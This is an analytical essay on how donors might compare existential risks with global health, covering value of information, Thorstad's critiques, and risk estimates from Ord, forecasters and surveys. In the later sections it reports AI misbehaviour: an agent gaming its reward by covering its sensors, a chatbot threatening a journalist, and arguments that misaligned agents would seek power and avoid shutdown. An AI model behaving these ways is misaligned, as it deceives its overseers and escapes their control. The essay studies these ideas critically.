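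The sums are now much larger. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports that the organisation directed over $1 billion in 2025. That December it committed $175 million to GiveWell's recommendations for 2026, and it has since raised that to $1 billion. GiveWell's *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) puts all of GiveWell's grants in 2025 at $418 million. Coefficient Giving calls the increase a one-off surge, made because it expects far more money for this kind of work in future and wants the charities to grow enough to use it. The decision shows that Coefficient Giving is far from dividing its money in fixed shares. It will also provide some evidence about how fast returns diminish in global health, where people can measure the results.

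Coefficient Giving spreads its money across different worldviews but says it has no precise formula for balancing them, so outsiders can't check whether a particular share is too large.

### What a cheap study is worth

People who are unsure which problem is best to work on can also put a little effort into finding out. The value of information is the gain they should expect from learning something before they choose.

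Suppose a donor with $10 million is choosing between two problems, P and Q. Each million does 10 units of good on P. There is a 25% chance that each million does 30 units on Q and a 75% chance that it does 2, so the expected value is 9 units per million. Without more information, the donor should fund P and do 100 units of good.

Now suppose that a study costing $200,000 would show which figure for Q is right. The donor would put the remaining $9.8 million into Q if the higher figure were right and into P otherwise. On average each million would do

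0.25 × 30 + 0.75 × 10 = 15 units,

for a total of 147. The study costs the donor 2 units of good that the money would have done on P, and raises the expected total by 47.

A less reliable study can still be worth buying. If it gives the right answer 80% of the time, whichever figure is true, it will favour Q 35% of the time. When it does, the expected value of a million spent on Q is only 18 units, because some of the favourable results are wrong. The donor's expected total is about 125, still well above 100.

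The study is worth funding only because it could change the donor's choice. If the best case for Q were 9 units per million, the donor would fund P whatever the result, and the $200,000 would be wasted. For someone with less than $600,000 to give, even the perfect study would cost more than it gained, unless other donors could use the findings too. Research is therefore a better use of money for large funders, or for small ones who publish their findings.

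The example also shows how little evidence it takes to justify an investigation. If everything else stays the same, the perfect study is worth its price when the chance that Q does 30 units per million is above about 1%. Moving the whole budget to Q without a study makes sense only when that chance is above about 29%. Between those figures, the donor can truthfully say that Q might be the most important problem, and should pay for the study but not commit the budget to Q without it.

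Real studies are rarely this good. No experiment can directly measure the chance that AI or an engineered pandemic will end humanity. titotal cites a forecasting tournament in which participants hardly changed their minds about such risks, even though the organisers paid them for persuading others. Research may do better on narrower questions, such as whether a safety technique works or whether a grant leads a government to change its policy. But those findings help with choosing between problems only if they could change the choice, and they may not be able to.

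## The case against measuring every problem by extinction risk

If people score every problem by how much work on it lowers the chance of extinction, malaria and factory farming will rank near the bottom whatever research shows about them. Critics say this biases the comparison from the start.

The reason for scoring problems this way is the number of people who might live in the future. Bostrom's 2013 paper supposes that a billion people live on Earth at any one time for another billion years. At 100 years per life, that makes 10^16 lives. Lowering the chance of extinction by a millionth of one percentage point, or 10^-8, would then save an average of

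10^16 × 10^-8 = 10^8 lives,

or 100 million. Saving that many people from malaria at $5,000 each would cost $500 billion. Anyone who accepts the calculation should therefore prefer even a very doubtful project against extinction to almost anything that only helps people now.

The philosopher David Thorstad accepts, for the sake of argument, that adding happy lives makes the world better. But he argues in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023) that such calculations exaggerate the value of reducing existential risk by many orders of magnitude. *Ethics* published the paper in 2024 as *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*; the calculations below come from the 2023 version.

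### Risk over all time and risk this century

Thorstad's first complaint is that Bostrom's figure describes the risk over the whole billion years, while people today can mainly affect the risk in their own century. If the risk is r in every century, the chance of surviving N centuries is

(1 − r)^N.

For humanity to have even a 10^-8 chance of lasting a billion years, or ten million centuries, the extinction risk must be below about two in a million per century. Ord puts the risk this century at about one in six, which is roughly 90,000 times higher. A reduction that looks tiny over all time may therefore require an enormous fall in the risk each century, mostly in centuries that nobody alive today can do much about.

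Ord replied to *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* in the comments on the Effective Altruism Forum. He agreed that humanity can last a billion years only if the risk becomes very low, but said that the project Bostrom was valuing doesn't have to lower it that far, as long as there is some chance, "say 1 in 1 million", that something else will. Some animals have faced a risk that low, such as the nautilus family, which has survived for about 500 million years.

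Ord is right about what the project has to do, but a one-in-a-million chance is too small to support Bostrom's figure. It would cut the expected number of future lives from 10^16 to 10^10, about as many as are alive now, and the project would save about 100 lives instead of 100 million. With a 1% chance, it would save about a million. Ord thinks the chance is much higher than one in a million, and Bostrom's estimates for a civilisation that settles other stars start at 10^32 lives, which is still a vast number when divided by a million. But using those estimates makes the case depend on a small chance of a very large future. Ord suggested that critics would do better to accept the averages and question whether people should go by them when so much of the value comes from unlikely outcomes.

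### Other dangers, now and later

Preventing one catastrophe is worth less if another is likely to follow. Thorstad calls the danger from everything else "background risk", and tests its effect on a 2017 estimate by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie. They imagined spending $250 billion to cut the risk of a biological catastrophe by 1% of its current level. They assumed that ten billion people would otherwise live on Earth for a million years, so extinction would mean losing 10^16 years of life. One of their three methods put the biological risk at between 0.005% and 0.014% a century, which gave a cost of $18 to $50 per year of life saved.

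Thorstad keeps those figures but lets other dangers end the future early. If b is the biological risk and r is the total risk in each century, cutting b by 1% in every century adds

10^12 × 0.01b / (r × (r − 0.01b))

years of life on average, where 10^12 is the number of years that ten billion people live in a century. Cutting b by 1% in this century alone adds only 10^12 × 0.01b / r.

| Cost per year of life saved | Total risk 20% a century | Total risk 1% a century |
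|---|---|---|
| Biological risk falls by 1% in every century | $7,100 to $20,000 | $18 to $50 |
| Biological risk falls by 1% in this century only | $35,000 to $100,000 | $1,800 to $5,000 |

Thorstad's benchmark for the best global health charities is about $100 per year of life. If the total risk is 20%, the biosecurity investment costs at least 70 times that, or at least 350 times if it works only in this century. If the total risk is 1%, it costs less than the benchmark, as long as it keeps working in every future century.

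The 20% column combines a pessimistic estimate of the total risk with a very low estimate of the biological part. Ord's total is nearly as high, but he puts engineered pandemics alone at about 3% this century. With b at 3% and r at 20%, the investment costs about $170 per year of life if it works only in this century and about $33 if it works in every century. So the result depends at least as much on the biological risk as on the background risk. Millett and Snyder-Beattie's other methods gave estimates of the biological risk from 0.00016% to 2%, a far wider range than that of reasonable estimates of r.

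Thorstad's more general point, which does not depend on biology, is that lowering this century's existential risk is less valuable if the risk stays high in later centuries. People usually argue for such work by saying that the risk is high. If the risk stays at r per century, surviving this century gives humanity an average of 1/r centuries, counting this one, which is five centuries at 20% and 100 at 1%. Lowering this century's risk by one percentage point therefore adds, on average, a twentieth of a century in the first case and a whole century in the second.

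Even if a high risk is easier to reduce, because work removes a fixed share of it, convincing people that the risk is 20% and not 1% does not raise the long-term value of the work. Suppose that some work removes 1% of the total risk this century. If r is the risk per century, the work adds 0.01r × 1/r, or a hundredth of a century, whatever r is. (A higher risk does mean that the work saves more people now alive, in expectation.) Ord pointed out that he had said much the same in *The Precipice*.

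The point also applies to asteroids, where the evidence is best. In *Is there actually a standard or convincing response to David Thorstad*, a forum thread from 2025, one participant argued that donations to asteroid monitoring do more than twice as much good in the long term as GiveWell's top charity does in the short term. Another replied that most people who care about the far future also expect serious danger from AI within decades. If those people are right, asteroid monitoring protects a much shorter future than the calculation assumes.

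### If the danger passes

The usual reply is that the risk won't stay high. On this view, which Thorstad calls the "Time of Perils Hypothesis", humanity is passing through an unusually dangerous period, and if it survives, the risk will fall by many orders of magnitude and stay low. People might spread to other planets, for example, or learn to control the technologies that now threaten them.

Nobody has to be confident of this for it to matter. Suppose the risk is 20% this century, with a 99% chance that it stays there for good and a 1% chance that it drops to one in a million per century. Surviving this century is then worth an average of

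0.99 × 5 + 0.01 × 1,000,000 ≈ 10,005 centuries,

about 2,000 times as much as if the risk were certain to stay at 20%. The cost of the biosecurity investment, counting only its effect this century, falls from between $35,000 and $100,000 per year of life to between $18 and $50. That is exactly where Millett and Snyder-Beattie started. If the 1% chance is of a fall to only one in 10,000 per century, the value rises about 21-fold and the cost is still above $1,600.

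An optimist needs only a small chance that the risk falls, but it has to fall very far and stay low. Thorstad doubts that future generations could manage this. If the present generation runs a one-in-ten risk, 100,000 later ones would have to run no risk to bring the average down to one in a million. Each would make all the sacrifices its caution required but bear only a tiny part of the loss from a catastrophe, and no generation can punish its descendants for being careless. Ord agrees that this is hard, and has suggested a constitution for humanity that would hold each generation to a share of a limited total risk.

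Another objection, from a participant in the 2025 thread, is that work against extinction might only postpone it, perhaps by a year, without making lasting safety much more likely. The participant knew of no detailed model linking such a delay to lasting safety. The calculation above assumes that a world saved from extinction this century is as likely to reach lasting safety as any other surviving world, but a world that has narrowly avoided one disaster may be unusually likely to suffer another.

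### How many people there will be

Estimates of the future population usually start from how many people a planet or galaxy could support. Thorstad objects that people in rich countries have long had fewer children than they could support. The world's fertility rate has fallen from over five children per woman in 1965 to about 2.3, and a population shrinks when the rate stays below about two.

Thorstad cites a projection by the demographers Michael Geruso and Dean Spears that only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born if fertility settles at 1.66 children per woman, even without an extinction catastrophe. The philosopher William MacAskill's illustration of humanity's possible future on Earth includes 50 million billion people. With 30 billion future lives, Bostrom's 10^-8 reduction in risk would save about 300.

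Ord thinks it is more reasonable to assume that people will roughly fill the space they have than to extend today's birth rates over millions of years. Others expect groups that have many children to make up a growing share of the population. Thorstad answers that fertility is falling quickly in those groups too, and that many people don't copy their parents' family size. These are good reasons to doubt a recovery, but they hardly rule one out over thousands of years, and even a 1% chance of a very large population would dominate the average. Thorstad adds that digital minds (conscious beings that run on computers) might be much more likely than humans to expand to whatever size their resources allow, if people programmed them to want to.

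Birth rates can matter even if people settle other stars. In a model by the philosopher Christian Tarsney, settlement spreads at a tenth of the speed of light, and spending a million dollars on survival does more good than spending it on global health if extinction risk is below about 1.3% per century. If each colony instead takes 1,000 years to fill up before its people move on, as Thorstad assumes, the risk has to be below about 0.15% per century.

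The case for treating extinction as a special kind of disaster is also weaker if other disasters can permanently shrink the population. In *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost Effective*, the economists Alexandrie and Eden examine the common argument that extinction matters most because it also prevents every later generation. Suppose a war kills a tenth of humanity. If the population soon recovers, later generations lose little, and extinction is far worse per death. But if the population stays a tenth smaller for good, the war prevents as many future lives per death as extinction would. Judging the war only by its chance of killing everyone would leave out nearly all of that harm.

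### Views that don't add up welfare

All of this assumes that the value of a population is the sum of the values of the lives in it, so that adding a trillion happy people improves the world a trillion times as much as adding one. *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (Tarsney and Thomas, 2020) examines what happens if that assumption is false.

In one thought experiment, ten billion people each have a welfare of 1. We can either raise everyone's welfare to 2 or create some number of new people with a welfare of 1.5. If we want to maximize total welfare, we should create the new people if there would be more than about 6.7 billion of them. If we want to maximize average welfare, we should help the existing people however many new people we could create, because helping them raises the average to 2, while adding people at 1.5 can never raise it above 1.5. So on the average view, the size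 of a future population doesn't automatically outweigh the welfare of people who already exist.

But the average also has to include everyone our choice doesn't affect, such as people in the past, wild animals and perhaps aliens. Suppose there are ten trillion of them, with an average welfare of 0. Raising the ten billion people to 2 now brings the average to only about 0.002, while creating a trillion people at 1.5 brings it to about 0.14. Tarsney and Thomas prove that as this unaffected population grows, the average view comes to agree with a view that adds up welfare but counts a new life as good only if its welfare is above that population's average.

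They argue that the unaffected population is large enough to make extinction matter much more on the average view than it first seems to. About 100 billion people have already lived, more than ten times as many as are alive now, and there are trillions of vertebrates and quintillions of insects. Giving animals less weight weakens the effect, and if the unaffected lives were better than future human ones, adding people would make the world worse on that view. Still, rejecting simple addition doesn't necessarily avoid the argument from large numbers.

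A "person-affecting" view gives a clearer reason not to measure every problem by extinction risk. In its simplest form, it counts benefits to people who already exist and gives no weight to creating happy people. Karnofsky has mixed feelings about this. In *Debating myself on whether extra lives lived are as good as deaths prevented*, on his blog Cold Takes, he doubts that giving a good life to someone who would otherwise never have existed is as good as preventing a premature death. He backs work on extinction risks mostly because he thinks they are very large and very neglected, and he would be less sure that people should work on them if they were very small.

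### Counting only people now alive

Many people who work on extinction risks argue that nobody needs to care about the distant future to worry about dying. A 1% chance of extinction within a lifetime means 80 million expected deaths among the eight billion people alive today. That makes the risk serious, but whether reducing it is the best use of money depends on how much of the risk the money would remove.

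Thorstad quotes a 2021 GiveWell figure of $5,000 to save a life from malaria. At that price, a billion dollars saves 200,000 people. To do as well as bed nets, a billion dollars spent against a 1% extinction risk has to remove one four-hundredth of that risk.

GiveWell (2021) put the average cost of saving a life at about $4,500 for money it directed in 2020. In its example from Guinea, that buys about 1,000 nets, which protect about 1,400 people and prevent 1.3 deaths. GiveWell counts this as one life saved because the gift leads other funders to move some of their money elsewhere. *How Much Does It Cost To Save a Life?* gives a 2024 estimate of $3,000 for seasonal malaria medicine in Nigeria. GiveWell's more recent guide for donors, *Want to help save the most lives possible*, gives a range of $3,500 to $5,500 across the charities it recommends. So $5,000 is still a fair benchmark, if slightly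 high.

Estimates for extinction risk vary far more. In *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* (2018), Gregory Lewis assumes a 1% chance of extinction this century and that spending a billion dollars a year would remove a hundredth of that risk. He counts only people already alive, who would lose an average of 32.5 years each. His mean estimate is $9,200 per year of life saved, or about $300,000 per life, with a range from $1,500 to $26,000 per year of life. Lewis concludes that reducing extinction risk is good value compared with extra healthcare in rich countries, but probably not the best buy for someone who counts only people already alive.

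A commenter on Lewis's post estimated a cost of $125 per life saved. The commenter put the chance of AI killing everyone within 50 years at one in ten, and assumed that a single extra billion dollars would remove a hundredth of that risk. Lewis used a tenth of the risk and a hundred times the spending, at $1 billion a year for a century. Millett and Snyder-Beattie's $250 billion investment, combined with Ord's 3% risk for engineered pandemics, gives a cost of about $104,000 for each present life saved.

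The costs run from a fortieth of the price of bed nets to 60 times that price, and nobody has measured how much risk the money removes, which is the most important assumption. The totals also treat everyone alive today as if they would still be alive when the catastrophe came, which makes the extinction projects look better than they are if the catastrophe is decades away. Bed nets mostly save young children, who have more years ahead of them than the average person. In favor of the extinction projects, work against the worst pandemics also helps against smaller ones, and another commenter thought that such side benefits could make work on existential risk ten times as valuable.

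The present-lives argument works for someone who thinks extinction risk is high and cheap to reduce. On more cautious estimates, reducing that risk is worth more than providing bed nets only if future generations are counted, so the long-term future still matters to the choice.

### What "most important" means on each view

Suppose a billion dollars would lower the chance of extinction this century by a thousandth of a percentage point, or one in 100,000. The same billion would save 200,000 people from malaria.

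| What the donor counts | Lives at stake | Average lives saved | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alive now | 8 billion | 80,000 | $12,500 |
| Present people and 30 billion future ones, on low birth rates | 38 billion | 380,000 | $2,600 |
| All future people, with ten billion alive at a time and a 20% risk in every century | 50 billion | 500,000 | $2,000 |
| The same, with a 1% chance that the risk falls to one in a million after this century | 100 trillion | 1 billion | $1 |

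The danger and the project are the same in every row. A donor who counts only people alive now can agree that this is the largest existential risk humanity faces and still regard malaria as the more important problem, because spending the billion on malaria saves more than twice as many of those people. In the second and third rows, the extinction project does about twice as much good as bed nets, but a modest error in its estimated effect would erase that gap. In the last row, it does 5,000 times as much good.

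Even in the last row, the most important problem need not be the worst risk, because money may do more to reduce a smaller risk. A donor who finds several rows plausible might divide the money between them, as Coefficient Giving does between worldviews, and would then have more than one answer to which problem matters most.

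## How large the risks are and how much precision the choice needs

To compare work to prevent extinction with other work, donors need some estimate of how likely each catastrophe is, no matter which lives they count. Published estimates for the same danger can differ by a factor of several hundred. Only some of these disagreements would change where the next billion dollars should go.

### Ord's estimates

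The best-known estimates of the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next hundred years are Ord's, in *The Precipice*. He put the chance at one in ten for AI that doesn't share human aims, one in 30 for engineered pandemics, one in 1,000 each for nuclear war and climate change, and one in a million for asteroids and comets. These are one person's judgements, and he warned that each could easily be three times too high or too low.

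With that margin, the AI risk could be anywhere from about 3% to 30% and the engineered pandemic risk from about 1% to 10%, so either might be larger. Nuclear war, at 0.03% to 0.3%, is below both. A factor of three seems too narrow for AI, though, because Ord called it the most speculative major risk in the book.

Ord returned to four of these risks in his February 2024 talk, *The Precipice Revisited*. He thought the risk from climate change had fallen and the risk from nuclear war had risen, while some changes in pandemics and AI had raised the risk and others had lowered it. He gave no new numbers because he had rounded most of the old ones to the nearest factor of ten, and none of the risks had changed that much.

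Ord's climate update shows how a risk can fall even as the middle of the estimated range gets slightly worse. Climate sensitivity is roughly the warming that would follow if carbon dioxide in the air doubled from its pre-industrial level. When Ord wrote the book, the UN's climate panel gave a two-thirds chance that it lay between 1.5°C and 4.5°C, which left about a one in six chance that it was higher. The panel has since narrowed the range to between 2.5°C and 4°C, and gives a 95% chance that sensitivity is below 5°C. The middle of the range has risen from 3°C to 3.25°C, but much of the existential risk came from the highest values, which now look less likely.

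Emissions are also on a lower path than many of the direst forecasts assumed. Ord says that people reduced the risk by emitting less than they would have, whereas the research on sensitivity showed that the risk had been lower all along. Someone judging whether climate work reduces the risk should credit it only for the lower emissions.

On nuclear war, he pointed to Russia's invasion of Ukraine and to an American-Russian arms treaty due to expire in February 2026. His estimate was low partly because nobody knew of a scientific mechanism by which a war with existing arsenals could cause human extinction, but he expected stockpiles to grow. On pandemics, scientists had produced Covid vaccines within a year, when the previous record was ten years, but AI was making it easier to learn how to engineer a pathogen.

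Ord's figure for AI risk dates from 2020, when the leading systems were agents trained to win games. By 2024 language models had replaced them, and Ord found it reassuring that language models are not inherently agents. But he also expected people to turn them into agents, and companies have since done so, which makes the point less reassuring now.

### Experts and superforecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes a forecasting tournament that ran from June to October 2022, ending shortly before ChatGPT came out. The participants were experts on the various dangers and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions over periods of up to two years. A catastrophe meant around 800 million deaths, a tenth of humanity. The median expert gave a 20% chance of a catastrophe by 2100 and a 6% chance of human extinction, while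 the median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%.

| | Ord: existential catastrophe in 100 years | Superforecasters: extinction by 2100 | Ord's figure divided by theirs |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 10% | 0.38% | 26 |
| Engineered pandemics | 3.3% | 0.01% | 330 |
| Nuclear war | 0.1% | 0.074% | 1.4 |

Part of the gap comes from the definitions, because Ord also counts a permanent collapse or tyranny that leaves people alive. Ord and the superforecasters both rank AI as the worst of these three risks, but they order the other two differently. For Ord, the risk from AI is 100 times the risk from nuclear war, while for the superforecasters it is five times.

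The specialists on each danger gave higher estimates, with medians of about 3% for extinction from AI and 0.55% for extinction from nuclear war. Both figures are roughly eight times the superforecasters', so the specialists also rated extinction from AI about five times as likely as extinction from nuclear war. The Forecasting Research Institute found that people who gave high estimates for one danger tended to give high estimates for the others. A general tendency to expect disaster has little effect on how the dangers rank, but it affects how work to prevent extinction compares with work on malaria.

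This was the tournament titotal cited as a case where argument changed few minds. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither group materially changed the other's views in four months. Who took part may explain some of the difference between the groups. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

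The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 38 shorter-range questions that resolved by mid-2025. The experts and superforecasters did about equally well on them overall. But both groups underestimated AI progress, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* On three tests of language models, the experts had given the actual results probabilities of 21% to 44%, and the superforecasters 7% to 20%. That is a reason to trust the superforecasters less on how fast AI will advance, but we can infer little from it about whether advanced AI would kill everyone.

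The wording of a question can affect the answer more than the choice of who answers it. In a separate survey, members of the public gave estimates of the chance of extinction about a million times lower when asked for odds, such as one in 10,000, than when asked for a percentage. An employee of the institute thought that the wording would affect experts and superforecasters less. That is likely, but nobody had tested it. If asking for odds lowered the specialists' 3% estimate for AI a thousandfold, the estimate would be one in 33,000, or 240,000 expected deaths among the eight billion people alive. Spending a billion dollars on reducing that risk would have to remove more than four-fifths of it to save as many people alive today as spending the money on malaria prevention could. If the wording lowered every estimate by the same factor, the estimate for AI would still be higher than the one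 for nuclear war.

### An official assessment and a newer survey

In 2022 the US Congress required an assessment of global catastrophic risks over the next 30 years. RAND (2024), a research organisation, prepared it for the Department of Homeland Security. The assessment covers AI, asteroids and comets, nuclear war, rapid climate change, severe pandemics and supervolcanoes. According to AEI, a Washington think tank, the law defines existential risk as the potential for human extinction, and global catastrophic risk as the risk of events that could significantly harm or set back civilisation globally.

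RAND's *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* estimates likelihoods only "where feasible", so it is hard to compare with Ord's table. It gives more detail on how the risks are changing. RAND expects the risk from asteroids and supervolcanoes to stay constant and thinks global catastrophic risk as a whole will probably rise over the coming decade.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, published in June 2026, gives more recent figures for AI. It is a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and then revise their answers. Between September and November 2025, 272 experts considered 24 AI risks over the next five years. For each risk they knew about, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm. The top level, "catastrophic", meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or comparable damage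 to something like democracy.

If companies and governments added no new safeguards, the experts on average gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of reaching that level. The average estimate was 21.5% for dangerous AI capabilities, 21.0% for AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks, 18.0% for the concentration of power, 16.6% for competition between developers and 12.8% for false information. These five also had the highest average severity.

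The study's 21% chance of catastrophe in five years and Ord's 10% chance of existential catastrophe in a century describe very different events. The study counts an event as catastrophic if it kills at least a million people or causes a financial loss of $100 billion, even if nobody dies. Ord suggests that Covid may have killed more than 25 million people, and he says it was not an existential risk. Forecasting tournaments that used a threshold of 800 million deaths produced estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030.

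The experts also disagreed more than the averages show. The 95% confidence interval for dangerous capabilities, 16.9% to 26.4%, describes the uncertainty in the panel's average rather than the spread of individual answers. The experts differed most over risks with no historical record, such as misalignment (AI systems pursuing goals that people did not intend). When the researchers asked each expert for three top concerns, no risk appeared on more than 27% of the lists. The panel may also have been more worried than other experts, since some members put themselves forward and most rated only risks in their own fields.

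The study ranks risks by severity and doesn't measure tractability. The closest it comes is a second scenario, in which companies and governments take "pragmatic and cost-effective" steps. In that scenario, the chance of catastrophe from competition between developers falls by ten points, to 7%, while the chance from weapons and cyberattacks, the larger risk, falls by nine points, to 12%. But the study gave no budget for these steps, and different experts may have imagined different policies, so a donor can't tell from these figures what another million dollars would achieve.

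### What kind of evidence stands behind each number

Estimates of asteroid risk come mostly from counting. If impacts large enough to end civilisation happen once every 100 million years on average, the chance of one in any century is one in a million. But Bostrom pointed out in his 2013 paper that when a calculated risk is very small, most of the real risk may come from the possibility that the calculation is wrong. If there is a one in 10,000 chance that astronomers have made a mistake and the true risk is 1%, that possibility alone adds another one in a million.

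The nuclear record is much shorter. The United States and Russia (formerly the Soviet Union) have both had nuclear weapons since 1949 and have never fought a nuclear war. If the risk of one had been 4% a year, the chance of avoiding it for all 77 years would have been about 4%. At 1% a year, the chance would have been 46%. The record is therefore good evidence against a yearly risk much above 4%, but only weak evidence about whether the risk is 1% or 0.1%.

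Near misses such as the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 suggest that the chance of nuclear war is not negligible, but how close they came to war is a matter of judgment. An estimate of extinction risk also needs the chance that a nuclear war would kill everyone. No record exists for that, so it depends on models of climate, farming and how people would cope. If the chance of a nuclear war this century is 30% and one such war in 300 would end humanity, the risk is 0.1%, which is Ord's figure.

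Pathogens have escaped from laboratories before, and Ord says the record is much worse than people realise. But no engineered pathogen is confirmed to have caused a pandemic, so estimates of the risk from engineered pandemics depend on guesses about what people will be able to make and who would want to release it.

Estimates of the risk from AI depend mostly on argument, supported by examples of small failures. In one experiment, researchers rewarded an agent for reducing the number of dry tomatoes it could see, and it learned to put a bucket over its head. In 2023 Microsoft released a chatbot that threatened a journalist, though Ord thinks it was imitating a vengeful character and did not want revenge. These cases show that training can produce behaviour nobody wanted, but not how likely such behaviour is to end in extinction.

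AI may rank first partly because it is so hard to study. Suppose ten newly proposed dangers each deserve an initial estimate of 10%, and thorough research would show that nine are harmless and one is certain to happen. If researchers can study only some of them, the estimates for most of those will drop to zero, while the unstudied dangers will stay at 10% and rank above them. People would still be right to worry more about the unstudied dangers, because 10% is the best estimate anyone can make, but they should expect most of them to turn out to be harmless.

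### Doubts about the argument for AI risk

A leading argument for existential risk from AI comes from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. It has six steps, all of which have to happen by 2070:

1. People become able to build powerful AI agents at an affordable price.
2. They have strong incentives to do so.
3. Building aligned agents is much harder than building misaligned ones that still look attractive to use.
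4. Some misaligned agents seek power over people in ways that have a large impact.
5. The problem grows until humanity has lost all power.
6. That loss is an existential catastrophe.

The overall chance is the product of the six probabilities, each estimated on the assumption that the earlier steps have happened. Someone who gives every step 92% gets about 61%, and someone who gives every step 46% gets about 1%. A twofold difference at each step therefore becomes a difference of about sixtyfold in the total.

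In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) challenges the third and fourth steps. Both depend on instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals will all seek power because power helps with almost any goal. Thorstad replies that an agent can find something useful without being willing to do anything to get it. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank for it, because he also cares about other people and the law. To support the argument's conclusion, its proponents have to show that many AI agents would want enough power to disempower humanity permanently, and would accept that result to get it.

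The usual evidence is that training often gives systems slightly wrong goals. Thorstad accepts this, but points out that an AI that valued green tea a little too highly would be misaligned but harmless. He also doubts that advanced systems would follow badly worded instructions literally. In a well-known example, a superintelligent system told to cure cancer as fast as possible gives everyone tumours to run more trials. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, which he describes as far from the best model, whether it would do this, and it refused on moral grounds.

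The refusal shows that GPT-4o could identify the right answer, but a system can identify what people want without having the same goal. Ord said in 2024 that the challenge had shifted from giving AI systems enough information about ethics to making them care about it.

Thorstad has a better case against the mathematical version of the argument. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved in 2021 that, in a certain sense, an agent with most possible goals does best by keeping its options open, which it cannot do if it is shut down. For example, suppose an agent can either shut down, which has one outcome, or enter a room where it can choose between two outcomes. There are six ways to assign rewards of 1, 2 and 3 to the three outcomes. Shutting down is best in two of them, and entering the room is best in four.

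Counting goals in this way doesn't show which ones training will produce. A person could help an old lady across the road, rob her, blackmail her or murder her, and most ways of ranking those four acts put a crime first. That gives us no reason to expect a crime from someone with a decent upbringing. Thorstad also imagines replacing the shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, such as counting different sheep. By the same reasoning, most agents would then choose to count sheep forever. If a clever agent would see that this was much the same as being shut down, we can't learn much from the number of states about what it would do in the original case either.

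The paper shows that these arguments don't establish their conclusion, not that the conclusion is false. If the person who gave every step 92% is persuaded to lower the fourth to 10%, their total falls from 61% to 6.6%, which is still twice Ord's estimate for engineered pandemics. If they also lower the third step to 10%, the total is 0.7%. The objections don't apply to the risk of people deliberately using AI to seize power or make weapons.

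### How low the bar should be

The philosopher Huw Price (2023) argues in *Big Bang, Low Bar* that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. He was responding to a *Nature* editorial that told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday".

His main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 and killed its crew of seven. Engineers had warned the night before that cold weather could damage the rubber seals in its rockets, and managers overruled them. NASA's managers aimed for a risk of one disaster in 100,000 launches, while engineers put the risk at about one in 100. Waiting for warmer weather would have done little harm compared with the loss of seven lives, so the engineers didn't need to prove that the seals would fail.

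The principle is easy to write as a formula. If a precaution costs C and removes a share f of a risk that would cause a loss L, it is worth taking when the probability is above

C / (f × L).

Doubling the number of lives at stake halves the probability of catastrophe needed to justify a precaution. Suppose the catastrophe would kill all eight billion people alive today, and the precaution costs a billion dollars that could otherwise save 200,000 people from malaria. If the money removes a hundredth of the risk, the risk must be above 0.25% for the precaution to save more lives in expectation. If it removes a thousandth, the threshold is 2.5%, and if it removes a ten-thousandth, the threshold is 25%. The superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% for AI exceeds only the first threshold, and Ord's 10% exceeds the first two.

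The bar for taking a risk seriously is much lower. Price suggests using commercial aviation as a guide, where about one flight in ten million has a serious accident. Ord's figures for AI, engineered pandemics, nuclear war, climate change and asteroids are all higher than that. Price's principle therefore supports the claim that each is a serious risk, but it can't show which one should get the next dollar.

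He also argues that the burden of proof falls on people who want to dismiss the danger, because wrongly ignoring it would do so much harm. That is right when the proposed response is cheap, such as funding research, but the argument is weaker when the response would itself do a lot of harm if the danger turned out to be imaginary. Price himself notes that criminal courts put the burden on the prosecution because a wrongful conviction is so harmful. A permanent ban on a useful technology therefore needs more evidence than a research grant.

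### The Pascal objection

If a large enough disaster can make up for any probability, however small, we might end up basing every decision on the wildest stories. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging. In the thought experiment, an unarmed stranger asks for your wallet and promises to use magic to save a vast number of lives in return. You think he is almost certainly lying. But if you give him a one in a trillion chance of telling the truth and he promises to save a thousand trillion people, handing over the wallet saves 1,000 lives on average, and he can raise the number if you hesitate.

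In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* (2023), Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues made a similar objection to concern about AI. They compared that concern to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because hell would be infinitely bad, however unlikely it is. They thought extinction from a rogue AI was possible but extremely unlikely, and that making it a global priority would take money and attention from harms such as surveillance and disinformation. They noted that humanity does not make asteroid defence a top priority either, though an asteroid could certainly kill everyone.

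The comparison with hell exaggerates the problem, because extinction does not have to count as an infinite loss. For someone who counts only people alive today, a one in a million risk means 8,000 expected deaths, and removing it would be worth about $40 million at the cost of saving a life from malaria. By that calculation, very unlikely dangers justify little spending. The objection is much stronger against someone who counts Bostrom's 10^16 future lives, since a one in ten billion chance of saving them is worth a million lives on average.

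The usual reply is that the disputed probabilities are not tiny. Even the superforecasters' 0.38% for AI is about one in 260, and Ord's figure is one in ten. Nobody would call it Pascal's mugging to refuse to board a plane with a one in 260 chance of crashing. Richards and colleagues don't say how unlikely they think extinction is, so it is hard to tell whether they disagree with the superforecasters. They do give reasons to think the chance is low. For example, they point out that AI depends on people to run power plants and make chips, and they expect clear warnings long before machines could do without us.

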